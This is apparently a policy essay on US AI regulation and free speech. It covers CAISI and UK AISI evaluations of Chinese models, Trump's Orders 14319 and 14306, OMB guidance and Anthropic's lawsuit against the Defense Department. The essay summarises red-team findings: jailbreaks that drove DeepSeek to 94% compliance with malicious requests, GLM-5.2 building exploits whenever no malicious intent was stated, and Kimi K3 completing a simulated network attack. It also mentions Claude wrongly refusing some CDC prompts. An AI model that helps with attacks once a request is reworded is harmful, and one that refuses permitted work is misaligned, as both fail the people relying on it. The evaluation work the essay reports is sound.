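Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reported that CAISI also asked the models "politically sensitive questions" and counted how often they repeated inaccurate or misleading narratives of the Chinese Communist Party (CCP). DeepSeek's models did so four times as often as the American ones. The rates were fairly low. Ticong's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (2025) gives 5% of English answers and 12% of Chinese answers for DeepSeek's V3.1, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models.

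Two months later CAISI did the same for Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, using a larger set of questions. CAISI reported a "CCP alignment score", the average share of the party's talking points that a model goes along with. Kimi's score was about 26% in Chinese, 7% in English and minimal in Spanish and Arabic. Although CAISI has a security remit, it published these figures on political speech but none on how Kimi handled malicious requests.

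CAISI's reports in 2026 were different.

| Model and date of report | Main comparison models | Safeguards | Political answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1, September 2025 | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss, Opus 4 | 94% compliance with malicious requests under a jailbreak, against 8% | Scored |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, December 2025 | GPT-5, Opus 4, gpt-oss, DeepSeek models | No figures | Scored in four languages |
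| DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Opus 4.6 | No figures | No figures |
| GLM-5.2, July 2026 | GPT-5.5, recent Opus models, other Chinese models | Refused most openly malicious hacking requests; never refused to build exploits | No figures |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Leading American models, GLM-5.2 | Did not stop the model attempting exploits | No figures |

CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro only for capability and cost. Its joint report with the British institute, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), is about hacking. The political scores may have disappeared because of growing alarm about what Chinese models could do to computer networks, but CAISI did not explain the change in these reports. Its mission still includes "malign foreign influence", so the scoring could return.

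In 2025, CAISI was measuring speech, although the cabinet secretary who oversaw it had objected to censorship. Sacks, Kratsios and Rubio had asked for this work in the AI Action Plan. To show that DeepSeek was unusual, CAISI had to ask OpenAI's and Anthropic's models the same political questions and grade their answers, so it was measuring American speech too. The American models did well, and nobody asked their makers to change anything. But a developer whose model had scored 15% would have had reason to worry about its federal contracts, and critics thought the AI Safety Institute's voluntary tests would put pressure on companies in the same way.

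The administration's supporters can answer that the test checks for foreign control, not opinions. The House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) made a similar case in April, calling DeepSeek a threat to national security partly because its model "covertly censors and manipulates information pursuant to Chinese law". If a foreign government shapes an assistant's answers without the user's knowledge, someone other than the user controls it, as in a prompt injection. People can object to that whatever their views on Taiwan. The argument is good, and it applies equally to American officials who secretly press an American developer to change its model's answers.

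Testers can't observe the control directly, so they infer it from a model's answers, and the resulting score can mislead. CAISI called Kimi "highly censored" when used in Chinese, but the score measures agreement with talking points, so a model that refused to discuss Tiananmen Square at all might be rated uncensored.

Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, counted refusals and omissions separately in 156,486 answers about 2,371 political figures. The answers came from 14 models from Western countries, China and Russia, in up to six languages. They found both behaviors in models from every region, mostly tailored to the provider's home audience. They counted a detail as omitted from an answer if enough of the other models mentioned it, a reasonable workaround that would miss omissions common to most models. They also cite earlier research in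 which Western models avoided topics banned in China when users wrote in simplified Chinese, so censored training text can produce some of the same behavior without any instruction from a developer.

Capability tests avoid these problems. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, as equal to Anthropic's Opus 4.6 in hacking ability. Britain's AI Security Institute, which answers to a government with different politics, got the same result on its narrow cyber tasks. No one has shown similar agreement about a political score.

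### A short list of forbidden help

Supporters of separation can concede that a rule against helping with pathogens is a rule about content. They can still argue that Congress could write a short list of catastrophic capabilities, such as biological weapons and attacks on power grids, and forbid agencies to go beyond it. Nothing on such a list would concern an opinion. American courts are wary of any law that singles out speech by subject, but they are much more hostile to laws that favour one viewpoint over another, which this list would not need to do.

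Some evidence suggests that developers already restrict political and cultural material much less than this dispute implies. Yu, Knox and Wang (2026), in *Understanding Content Moderation in Large Language Models through Restricted Books*, asked six American and Chinese models about 400 books, half of which people had tried to have removed from American schools or libraries. Only 30 of the 40,800 answers were refusals, so a tester trying to break the models' refusals would have almost nothing to test on this subject. The models were 8 to 15 percentage points more likely to add warnings to answers about the challenged books, and a test that counts refusals would miss this steering. Well-known library books are also an easy case, and the result may not apply to jokes about a candidate.

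The list is harder to apply to hacking. An exploit is a program that takes advantage of a flaw. A defender may write one to show that the flaw is serious, and a criminal could write the same program. CAISI explained that many cyber tasks are "dual-use", so for its GLM-5.2 tests it wrote 30 requests that each stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when CAISI used whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on it. The jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed.

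CAISI then gave GLM-5.2 ten tasks that involved building working exploits, without stating a malicious purpose. The model never refused, in sessions of up to 300 turns. Its earlier refusals had depended on users stating bad intentions, which a competent criminal would not do. Kimi K3's safeguards did no better. In one of ten attempts, Kimi K3 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which UK AISI and CAISI estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours.

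A law requiring models to refuse "help with cyberattacks" would not settle what GLM-5.2 should have done with those ten tasks. If the model refused them all, people who repair software would lose its help. Z.ai's own work illustrates that loss. Alongside its next model, GLM-5.3, it published a ledger of 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, including parts of the Linux operating system, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*.

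Z.ai responded by reserving the most sensitive exploit features for vetted security partners, a form of restricted release that American developers also use. In its draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute had similarly advised companies to consider limiting risky capabilities to users who are less likely to misuse them. This approach reduces the need to judge text by its wording. But someone has to decide who counts as a legitimate researcher, and a student or hobbyist without an employer may be denied access. This restricts access to lawful technical information, though not on political grounds.

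Biology is harder because a dangerous question and a student's question can be identical. CAISI described its cyber requests as malicious but its biology queries only as "sensitive". GLM-5.2 answered more of the biology queries than the American models did, but fewer than other Chinese models. CAISI presented the gap with the American models as a weakness in GLM-5.2's safeguards, but some of the extra answers may have been appropriate responses to legitimate questions. Outsiders can't check because the questions are private, presumably to avoid showing attackers where to look. CAISI also graded the answers for compliance and detail but not accuracy, so a detailed but useless recipe would look as dangerous as a correct one.

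Another weakness of the comparison with American models is that CAISI tested them with their makers' filters in place, as the public would use them, but tested the Chinese models without added filters, as someone who downloaded them would. The results fairly show what a user can get, but they are weaker evidence of which company trained its model more carefully.

The U.S. AI Safety Institute advised developers to count only the risk that a model adds to what people can already do with existing tools. This principle would shorten the list of forbidden answers, since a model would not need to refuse to repeat a textbook. But the added risk changes as models improve and information spreads. Congress could therefore set the restricted subjects by statute, but it would have to leave the individual questions to experts, who would revise them in private. Andreessen's suspicion of expert managers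 applies to that arrangement as much as to any other. A statute can still prevent the kind of expansion seen at CISA. Officials with authority over pathogens could make bad decisions about pathogens, but they would need a new law before they could extend their work to elections.

Such a law could be censorship in the strict sense, depending on what it required. Requiring developers to test their models and publish the results would not suppress speech. But if Congress ordered developers to make their models refuse certain requests, it would suppress some lawful speech, including scientific information that libraries may lend to anyone. The courts would then have to decide whether the danger justified doing so.

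Refusals also do little to prevent misuse of models that anyone can download. CAISI warned that people who run such a model themselves can bypass its safeguards, however robust. A legal duty to refuse would therefore constrain companies that host their own chatbots much more than it would constrain a criminal with a copy of GLM-5.2.

This is one reason to put more weight on tests of what a model can do. For its capability tests, CAISI switched off the American models' outer filters to see what the models could do at their best. Such tests don't require a view on what a model should say. But when a test finds a dangerous ability, the developer still has to withhold the model, limit who uses it, or make it refuse some requests. Withholding the model means losing its revenue, and limiting access means losing most of its users, so a company with millions of customers will usually prefer refusals,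 which again require a rule about content.

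## The view that the new federal policy is itself censorship

A developer's decision to train refusals into its model is private as long as no official dictates it. Critics of the Trump administration think officials have begun to dictate such decisions. In July 2025 Trump told agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, so someone in the government has to judge whether a model meets both standards. *Trump's executive orders politicize AI* (2025), published eight days later by the Washington think tank Brookings, said this sounded like "top-down censorship from the president".

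Brookings noted that Trump, who had spent his first term accusing social media platforms of silencing conservatives, had now set an ideological test of his own. Brookings thought this went beyond jawboning, or informal government pressure, because agencies would refuse to deal with any developer whose model failed the test. It compared the policy with China's, under which models must follow the Communist Party's line. The comparison goes too far, because Chinese rules bind companies that offer chatbots to the public, while Trump's order binds agencies and affects only developers who want to sell to them.

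Civil liberties groups and libertarians have focused on the government's treatment of one company, Anthropic, which refused to let the military use its models without limits. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE, 2026), a free-speech group, filed a court brief supporting Anthropic, jointly with the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the Cato Institute and two other organisations. The ACLU (2026) and the Center for Democracy & Technology filed another. Cato is a libertarian think tank that generally opposes AI regulation. On its blog, Londono (2026) warned in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* that the government's power to sanction AI companies has few clear limits and puts protected expression at risk. The same concern applies to any scheme that lets officials examine models before release.

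### What Order 14319 requires

Trump told agency heads to buy only models "developed in accordance with" two principles, according to the Federal Register. The first, truth-seeking, requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and admit uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. Under the second, ideological neutrality, a model must not "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion), and its developer must not intentionally build in partisan judgments.

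The neutrality principle has two exceptions. A model may write a partisan speech for a user who asks for one. A developer may also build in a partisan judgment that users can readily see, and Trump told the White House budget office, OMB, to let vendors meet this part of the principle by disclosure. A vendor could, for example, hand over the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before any user's question. Read literally, the order lets a company sell an agency a slanted model if users can readily see the slant, although that is hard to reconcile with the demand for a "nonpartisan" tool.

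The order covers only federal purchases, and Trump wrote that the government should be "hesitant to regulate the functionality of AI models" in the private market. The order makes allowances for technical limits and national security systems, and it directs OMB to give vendors latitude in how they comply. The penalty for breaking the terms is modest. A vendor gets a reasonable time to fix the problem, and pays the cost of removing the model if it fails to do so and the agency ends the contract. The order does not impose fines or bar vendors from bidding for other work.

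The order's definition of DEI is its worst-drafted part. It includes the suppression of facts about race or sex, which few people would defend in a chatbot, but also the "incorporation of concepts" such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. An official at the housing department who asks a chatbot why some neighbourhoods have few black homeowners might reasonably expect the answer to mention systemic racism, at least as an explanation that many scholars accept and others dispute. Trump listed no dogmas of the right, so if "incorporation" covers such an answer, the order penalises one side's ideas.

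### What vendors must disclose

Russell Vought, OMB's director, issued the office's guidance as memorandum M-26-04, three weeks after its deadline of 20 November 2025. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) repeats both principles but leaves the words "such as DEI" out of the second, along with the whole account of what DEI includes. The omission makes the memorandum easier to defend, because the rule that agencies apply no longer names a disfavoured ideology.

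Agencies must ask every vendor of a language model for four things:

- its acceptable use policy;
- a model, system or data card, the developer's summary of how it trained and tested the product;
- guides for users;
- a way for users to complain about outputs that violate the principles.

Most large developers publish the first three anyway. An agency that wants more assurance may also ask for system prompts, the kinds of output that safety filters restrict, and the results of the vendor's own bias tests. It may ask about training done abroad and about changes made to comply with any government's rules other than the US federal government's, including Colorado's and China's. Vought advised agencies not to demand model weights where they can avoid it.

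He did not set a passing score, a list of topics or an official test, but he told agencies to state in contracts which requirements are material to eligibility and payment, so that they can end the contract of a vendor who refuses to correct a violation. Agencies must also give their staff a way to report offending outputs. A case would probably begin when an employee reports an answer they dislike, and a contracting officer with no particular training in political philosophy would decide whether the employee was right.

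Parts of the new policy resemble the duty to report red-team results under Biden's Order 14110. Vought's optional list includes red-teaming against "incidents of bias in generated output". An important difference is that Biden's duty would have applied to the largest models whether or not their makers sold anything to the government, while a company can avoid Vought's requests by not bidding. In both cases, though, a developer gives officials evidence about its model's opinions, knowing that they may not like it.

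Vought gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules, and told them to amend existing contracts, where practicable, before extending them. In May, the Department of Energy (2026) wrote in an acquisition letter that agencies must enforce the principles. But no agency is publicly known to have ended a contract under the order yet, and the memorandum expires in December 2027 unless OMB renews it.

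### State laws and "truthful outputs"

In Order 14365, issued the same day as Vought's memorandum, Trump argued that some state AI laws make models produce false outputs. His example was Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination, which he said might force models to give false results to avoid treating protected groups differently. He told the Commerce Department to identify state laws that require models to alter truthful outputs, and the Federal Trade Commission to explain when federal law against deceptive business practices overrides them. The theory is that a company deceives its customers when it changes a true answer into a false one, so a state can't require the change.

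The theory fits Colorado's law badly. It would make sense for a law that forbade a chatbot to give an accurate crime statistic, but Colorado's is mainly about decisions such as who gets a job, a loan or a flat. Software that ranks job applicants makes a prediction, and whether the ranking is "true" depends on what the employer set it to predict. Software trained on the decisions of a manager who rarely hired women may predict that manager's choices very accurately and still be a poor guide to who would do the job well, so changing its ranking would not falsify anything.

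Order 14365 also weakens the administration's claim to be acting only as a customer. Under Order 14319, a developer can ignore the principles if it doesn't sell to the government. But if the Federal Trade Commission could treat altered outputs as deception, it would be deciding for the whole market which outputs are true. A commission with different politics could then take action against a chatbot whose answers about vaccines it considered false, which is close to what Republicans accused Biden's officials of wanting.

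So far the order has had less legal effect than its text claims, and GovWin's *White House Expands Stance on Federal AI Regulation*, a guide for contractors, predicted that states would challenge it. Trump did extend to the states the principle that a customer can set terms for what it buys, saying that the federal legislation he wanted should not override their rules on the AI they buy.

### Anthropic and the Defense Department

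The Trump administration has punished Anthropic severely over what officials called ideology, but it did not use Order 14319 to do so. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. Anthropic loosened its usual terms for them but kept two prohibitions, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, accepted those terms and in July 2025 gave Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn it began asking for a contract allowing "all lawful uses".

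*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, recounts that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the department that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do in surveillance. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept the department's terms. Otherwise he would designate the company a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to serve. The second threat implied that Anthropic was essential to national security, which contradicted the first threat's treatment of it as a danger.

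Amodei publicly refused on the 26th. The next afternoon Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" on social media and told every federal agency to stop using its products. About an hour later Hegseth accused it of placing "Silicon Valley ideology above American lives" and announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. The formal designation followed in early March under two laws. Anthropic estimated that the measures would cost it several billion dollars in 2026. On 4 March, after the designation had been signed, Emil Michael, who had written the memorandum justifying it, emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

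These limits existed only in the contract and were not output restrictions in the ordinary sense. Lin found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see how the department used Claude. The record included one episode of unwanted refusals, in 2025, when Claude declined some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and the agency seems to have been satisfied.

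Because the government had relied on two laws, Anthropic had to sue in two courts, and they disagreed.

| | Northern District of California, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Actions reviewed | Trump's and Hegseth's announcements; designation under a 2010 defence law | Exclusion under a 2018 supply chain law |
| What counts as a risk | An adversary may sabotage or subvert a system | Any person may manipulate a product so as to deny its function, whatever the motive |
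| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| First Amendment | Violated | Not violated |
| Result | For Anthropic on most claims | For the government, by two votes to one |

Lin relied on the officials' own words, including Michael's statement in his memorandum that the risk rose when Anthropic began engaging in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Michael's main technical fear, that Anthropic could disable Claude during an operation, was unfounded, because a deployed model doesn't change and Anthropic cannot access it. At the hearing, Lin asked the government's lawyer whether ending a contract purely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment, and the lawyer did not answer yes or no.

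According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the D.C. Circuit majority that Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior whenever it trains a new version, and that the department could not use systems "trapped in amber". The court assumed that the company's intentions were noble but thought them irrelevant. It agreed that Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety was protected speech, but found that the department had excluded the company for refusing the contract term, not for its views.

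*Of Free Speech Claims and Supply Chain Risks* (Calvert, 2026) argued in April that Anthropic's claim depended on the government having punished it for publicly expressing its positions and for sticking to them. Lin in effect found that the government had punished Anthropic for expressing its positions, while the D.C. Circuit found that the government had responded lawfully to Anthropic's refusal to give them up. The evidence better supports Lin's finding. The prohibitions had been in place for two years without anyone calling Anthropic a risk, and in the California case the government argued that the company might secretly alter its models whatever the contract allowed. If so, Anthropic's signature on 27 February would not have removed the danger that supposedly justified the exclusion.

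Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October, and the request was still pending in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Defense Department may keep Claude out of its systems and out of its contractors' work on them, while Lin's ruling goes against the government-wide ban and the wider boycott. Other parts of the government never seemed very worried about using Anthropic's models. By the spring, according to news reports, the National Security Agency and NASA were using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model.

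If Lin's findings survive appeal, this was censorship in the strict sense, since officials used state power to punish lawful speech and to deter others from speaking. It is also much better documented than anything critics have alleged about Biden's AI policy, because officials set a deadline, made an explicit threat and publicly announced the penalty. But the speech was Amodei's, and nobody had objected to what Claude wrote.

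FIRE goes further in its brief, arguing that Claude is itself expressive, that Anthropic's safeguards embody the company's values, and that an official who demands their removal is demanding that the company change its point of view. Berry, Bennett and colleagues (2026) summarise the same position for Cato in *Anthropic v. Department of War*. Lin noted that deciding this was unnecessary. If a higher court accepts the argument, the First Amendment would protect refusals from federal interference, whether they concern nerve agents or rude jokes. It would also make a law requiring either kind of refusal harder to defend.

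### The buyer's defence

The administration defends its purchasing rules on the grounds that the government is a customer, and nobody has a right to sell it software. An agency can set requirements for what it buys, and surely it can require that a chatbot answering questions about pensions get the facts right and not express political views. Citizens will take the chatbot's answers as the government's own, and governments may decide what they say. A developer who dislikes the terms can sell whatever it likes to everybody else. Even Lin wrote that the department was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice".

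On this view, neutrality is also the opposite of censorship. Trump's own example is a rule that a model must celebrate white people's achievements as readily as anyone else's, which leads to more speech. The order allows partisan writing for any user who asks for it, and a left-wing administration could not lawfully build its own dogmas into an agency's chatbot while the order stood. Seen this way, Trump is removing restrictions that private companies had imposed on federal employees.

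Courts would test this defence under the doctrine of unconstitutional conditions. The government may not make people give up a constitutional right in return for a benefit, even one it could have refused them, but it may define what its money pays for. In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991) the Supreme Court let the government fund family planning clinics on condition that the funded projects did not counsel patients about abortion. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013) it struck down a requirement that groups fighting AIDS with federal money adopt a policy opposing prostitution, because the requirement also governed what the groups said outside the programme with their own money.

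A contract term about how the agency's copy of a model behaves is probably lawful. A term about how the company trains the model it sells to the public is much more doubtful. Trump's phrase "developed in accordance with" suggests a term of this second kind, since developers usually train one large model and adapt it for different customers. Vought's memorandum makes the policy easier to defend in court because it accepted evidence about the model, the system or the application, so a vendor could comply by giving an agency's version its own instructions. Anthropic already made separate models for national security customers. A small company might not be able to afford a second version, and then the government's preferences would in practice shape the public one. Brookings expected the burden to fall hardest on such firms. This is a real problem, but a court would probably see it as an ordinary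 result of having a very large customer.

The defence does not cover Hegseth's announcement, because a customer can stop buying from a company but can't normally forbid its other suppliers to deal with that company. The Supreme Court held in *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996) that contractors keep some First Amendment protection against retaliation, which courts weigh against the government's interest in getting its work done. Lin thought this test did not apply, because the government had acted as a sovereign rather than a buyer, but held that Anthropic would win under it anyway.

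The exclusion that the D.C. Circuit upheld is a harder case. It concerns the department's own systems, but it works by declaring the supplier a security risk. Judge Karen Henderson pointed out in her dissent that whoever replaces Anthropic must "agree to the Secretary's demands" or risk the same label. An ordinary buyer who can't agree on terms finds another supplier, and Amodei had offered to help the department switch.

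Brookings made a separate legal argument about vagueness, citing Justice Antonin Scalia's 2015 warning that unclear laws invite arbitrary power. Scalia was writing about a criminal sentencing law. In *National Endowment for the Arts v. Finley* (1998), the Supreme Court was far more tolerant of a vague standard for arts grants, reasoning that vagueness does less harm when the government is funding something than when it is punishing someone. The objection would therefore probably fail in court, but it's still a good practical one, because companies need to understand a standard to comply with it.

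### Defining neutrality

In July 2025 the office of Andrew Bailey, Missouri's attorney general, wrote to the heads of Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta about their chatbots, which had ranked Trump last when asked to rank the last five presidents from best to worst on antisemitism. The office complained, in a letter quoted by Brookings, that the chatbots appeared to "disregard objective historical facts". But no fact settles such a ranking. A model could refuse to rank the presidents. It could describe each president's record and leave the user to judge, which doesn't fulfill the request. Or it could rank them by stated criteria, and people who preferred other criteria would object. A company that wanted to avoid another letter would probably choose refusal, and an official would then have caused a restriction on what a model says about politics.

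Bailey was a state official and was not enforcing the federal order, but federal contracting officers will face the same kind of complaint. Trump's two principles, truth-seeking and neutrality, can conflict. On a question such as who won the 2020 election, the truthful answer favours one party's account over what many in the other believe. Neither Trump nor Vought wrote that truth takes priority, though both listed it first. In a footnote, Vought observed that truth-seeking would probably matter more than neutrality for a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents. Much of the government's security work is similar, and the order should be nearly harmless for tools that do it.

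The most workable definition of neutrality is equal treatment. A tester writes pairs of requests, such as an essay for stricter gun laws and an essay against them, and checks whether the model puts equal effort into both. Vought gave prompt pairs as an example of a bias test. The tester doesn't need to know which side is right, but this is also the method's weakness, because the two sides aren't always equally well supported. A model that puts equal effort into arguing that vaccines cause autism and that they don't would get a perfect score for neutrality but fail at seeking the truth.

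### Whether the models' answers changed

If the order worked as its critics fear, chatbots' answers to political questions should have shifted after July 2025. No published study seems to have isolated such an effect. The closest is a test OpenAI published in October 2025, which used about 500 prompts on 100 topics, worded from neutral to politically loaded. OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models showed about 30% less political bias than their predecessors. But GPT-5 came out two weeks after Trump signed the order, so OpenAI must have done most of the work on the models beforehand. OpenAI also designed the test and had a model do the grading. The following month, Anthropic released a paired-prompt test and scored its own models and several rivals, but a single round of scores cannot show a change.

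Independent studies have the same gap. The 2026 study of restricted books, for example, had no earlier round for comparison. A proper test would put the same political questions to versions of each model from before and after the order, with some developers that sell nothing to the government as a control group. Even a clear difference would be hard to interpret, because Google had already started correcting Gemini in February 2024, and companies had commercial as well as political reasons to stop their chatbots from lecturing people.

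The order may also have its largest effects where outsiders can't see them. An agency's version of a model can have its own instructions, and the public can't query it. Vendors' bias tests would help, but Vought let each agency decide whether to request them and did not require anyone to publish the results.

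## What the June 2025 cybersecurity order changed

Order 14319 requires agencies to consider a language model's outputs before buying the model. Order 14306, the cybersecurity order Trump signed seven weeks earlier, has no such rule, although the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) presented it as a turn away from censorship. The old and new rules are both public, so anyone can check whether the old ones involved censorship.

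Trump kept Order 14144, Biden's cybersecurity order of January 2025, in force and edited it line by line. The Congressional Research Service's *Changes to National Cyber Policy in the Trump Administration* (2025) contrasts this with critical infrastructure, where the administration ordered a review of earlier policies. The two versions of the order are therefore easy to compare. If Biden had told agencies to restrict what AI models say, the instruction should be among the passages Trump struck out, or at least somewhere in the original text.

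### The two versions of the AI section

One of the eleven sections of Biden's order, *Strengthening and Promoting Innovation in the Nation's Cybersecurity* (White House, 2025), dealt with AI and gave agencies five sets of instructions. Trump replaced it with a section containing two sets, which the Federal Register prints in full.

| Subject | Order 14144, January 2025 | Order 14306, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
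| Opening statement | AI could find new vulnerabilities quickly, detect more threats and automate defence; the government must speed up its development and use | AI could do the same things; no call for the government to speed anything up |
| Energy pilot | The Energy Department tests AI for defending energy infrastructure, starting within 180 days of the end of a Defense Department contest in automated bug-finding | Deleted |
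| Military programme | The Defense Department sets up a programme to use advanced AI models for cyber defence, within 270 days | Deleted |
| Research datasets | Four agencies give priority to funding large labelled datasets and open existing ones to academics, within 150 days | The same four agencies open existing datasets by 1 November 2025; funding deleted |
| Research priorities | The same four agencies give priority to research on how people and AI work together on cyber defence, the security of AI coding tools, the design of secure AI systems, and cyber incidents involving AI | Deleted |
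| AI software vulnerabilities | The Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the director of national intelligence add them to existing vulnerability management, within 150 days | Same instruction in the same words, due by 1 November 2025, with two more White House offices coordinating |

Neither Biden's version nor Trump's mentions speech, misinformation, bias or what a chatbot may tell its users. The only model output mentioned in either is computer code. Biden's version called for research on whether code written by AI tools is secure, and Trump deleted that provision.

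As the White House said, the new section concerns vulnerabilities, but the old one did too. Biden's order had set a deadline of 15 June 2025 for adding AI flaws to existing vulnerability management, nine days after Trump signed the new order. Trump's order assigned the same task to the same officials and extended the deadline by four and a half months.

Much of what Trump deleted from Biden's order also concerned vulnerabilities. Biden had suggested that the energy pilot cover vulnerability detection and automatic patching, and two of his four research priorities concerned the security of AI systems or the code they write. On paper, Order 14306 left the government with less work to do on AI vulnerabilities. The practical loss may have been small, since many of the efforts in Biden's order had never started and agencies can do such research without a presidential instruction.

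Specialists summarised the short new section differently. The Congressional Research Service thought it limited agencies' AI work to improving the automation of cybersecurity. CyberScoop's *Trump cyber executive order takes aim at prior orders, secure software, identity* (2025) described a narrower focus on academic access to datasets. Defense One's *Trump limits use of cyber rules to punish US hackers, election meddlers* (2025) emphasised that agencies must treat AI software flaws like any other cybersecurity risk, which is the closest of the three summaries to the order's text. None of the three found a rule about speech that Trump had removed.

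### The rest of Order 14144

Most of Biden's order is about software suppliers, encryption, internet routing, satellites and the tools agencies use to detect intruders. Its references to sharing information are about data on attacks. It defines 29 terms, from "artifact" to "zero trust architecture", and none of them concerns what people say or read.

The section on digital identity has more to do with civil liberties. Biden encouraged agencies to consider accepting digital documents, such as the mobile driving licences that some states issue, from people applying for public benefits. He also wrote that issuers should not be able to track when or where people show the documents. Trump deleted the section. The White House said he had removed "a mandate for U.S. government issued digital IDs for illegal aliens", but the section did not require anyone to issue anything and did not mention immigrants.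 Jeremy Grant, coordinator of the Better Identity Coalition, which campaigns for secure digital identity, made the same point to CyberScoop.

Some of the White House's other complaints match the text better. Trump deleted Biden's plan to make federal software suppliers certify their security practices and send CISA the evidence. The White House's description of that plan as "unproven and burdensome software accounting processes" was hostile but recognisable.

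The remaining candidate is the section on sanctions, where Biden did write about elections.

### Sanctions and "domestic political opponents"

In April 2015 President Barack Obama signed Order 13694, which lets the Treasury freeze the property of people responsible for certain cyberattacks. Biden rewrote that order's main paragraph in Order 14144. The new version let the Treasury act against "any person" it found responsible for, or complicit in, harmful cyber activity that came wholly or substantially from outside the United States. The activity also had to threaten national security, foreign policy or the economy, and to fall into one of six categories, such as ransomware or an attack on critical infrastructure. Another was tampering with, altering or misappropriating information to interfere with or undermine "election processes or institutions".

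Trump changed "any person" to "any foreign person" in two places in the sanctions rules and made no other change to them. The White House said the change limited sanctions to foreign actors, prevented "misuse against domestic political opponents", and clarified that sanctions "do not apply to election-related activities".

Order 14306 made a real change by limiting cyber sanctions to foreigners. The government could previously freeze, without a trial, the property of an American who knowingly helped a Russian ransomware gang. Under the new wording, it would have to prosecute him instead. But the Congressional Research Service could find no case in which the government had used cyber sanctions against anyone in the United States, and concluded that the change appeared to match existing policy. Trump also did not define "foreign person" in the order, so it's unclear whether the government could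 still sanction, for example, a Russian citizen living in Ohio.

No one has identified the political opponents, and CyberScoop could not tell whom the White House meant. According to Defense One, the underlying claims that officials had used cyber and surveillance powers against Trump and his allies were unproven.

The fact sheet's statement about elections is wrong. Trump left the election category as Biden wrote it, so the Treasury can still freeze the property of a foreign hacker who alters a voter database. He also left in place his own Order 13848 of September 2018, which authorises sanctions for foreign interference in American elections. Defense One reported, apparently relying on the fact sheet, that the government would no longer use the rules to deter election meddling. The law still allows these sanctions, though the administration may be reluctant to impose them.

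On a more sympathetic reading, the change protects Americans' speech. If foreign hackers stole a campaign's emails and an American website published them, the Treasury might, under Biden's wording, have treated the site's owner as complicit in misappropriating information to undermine an election, and frozen the owner's bank account. Publishing newsworthy documents is often lawful speech, so this could have amounted to censorship in the strict sense, and Trump's amendment rules it out for Americans. But the danger was hypothetical and had nothing to do with AI. The clause also would not easily have reached the posts at issue in *Missouri v. Biden*, because someone who posts the wrong date for an election makes a false statement but doesn't tamper with anyone's information.

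Obama had limited sanctions to "significant" events, and the Congressional Research Service notes that Biden removed that threshold. Trump could have restored it if his administration had mainly feared abuse of the sanctions power, but he did not.

### What "censorship" might have referred to

Nothing in the text fits the word, so the word's meaning has to be inferred from other sources. The White House did not immediately answer CyberScoop's questions, so the evidence below is circumstantial.

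The phrase may have been aimed at other programmes. CyberScoop suggested that the White House was alluding to a congressional Republican report claiming that the Biden administration had used AI to promote censorship. The AI section gives this some support, because two of the four agencies that lost their research and funding instructions were the National Science Foundation and the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent. Both had figured in the dispute over social media moderation, and someone who distrusted them might have seen any instruction to fund AI research as an invitation to more censorship. The law firm A&O Shearman read the phrase as the reason for ending some of the government's AI research.

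This explanation is hard to square with Biden's order, which specified the research topics, all of them about cyber defence. Trump also deleted the energy pilot and the military programme, which other departments were to run, and let the National Science Foundation keep its work on datasets. The White House may have been thinking of Biden's main AI order, which Trump had already revoked in January, or of the AI Safety Institute, which Lutnick had renamed three days before Order 14306 and which the order does not mention.

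Another possibility is that the phrase "rather than censorship" was meant to warn agencies against interpreting "vulnerability" too broadly. Neither Biden's Order 14144 nor Trump's order defined "AI software vulnerability", although Biden's defined "patch". An official who combined Order 14144 with the broad definition of red-teaming in Biden's 2023 order could have started logging a chatbot's offensive answers alongside software bugs, and the phrase might have discouraged this.

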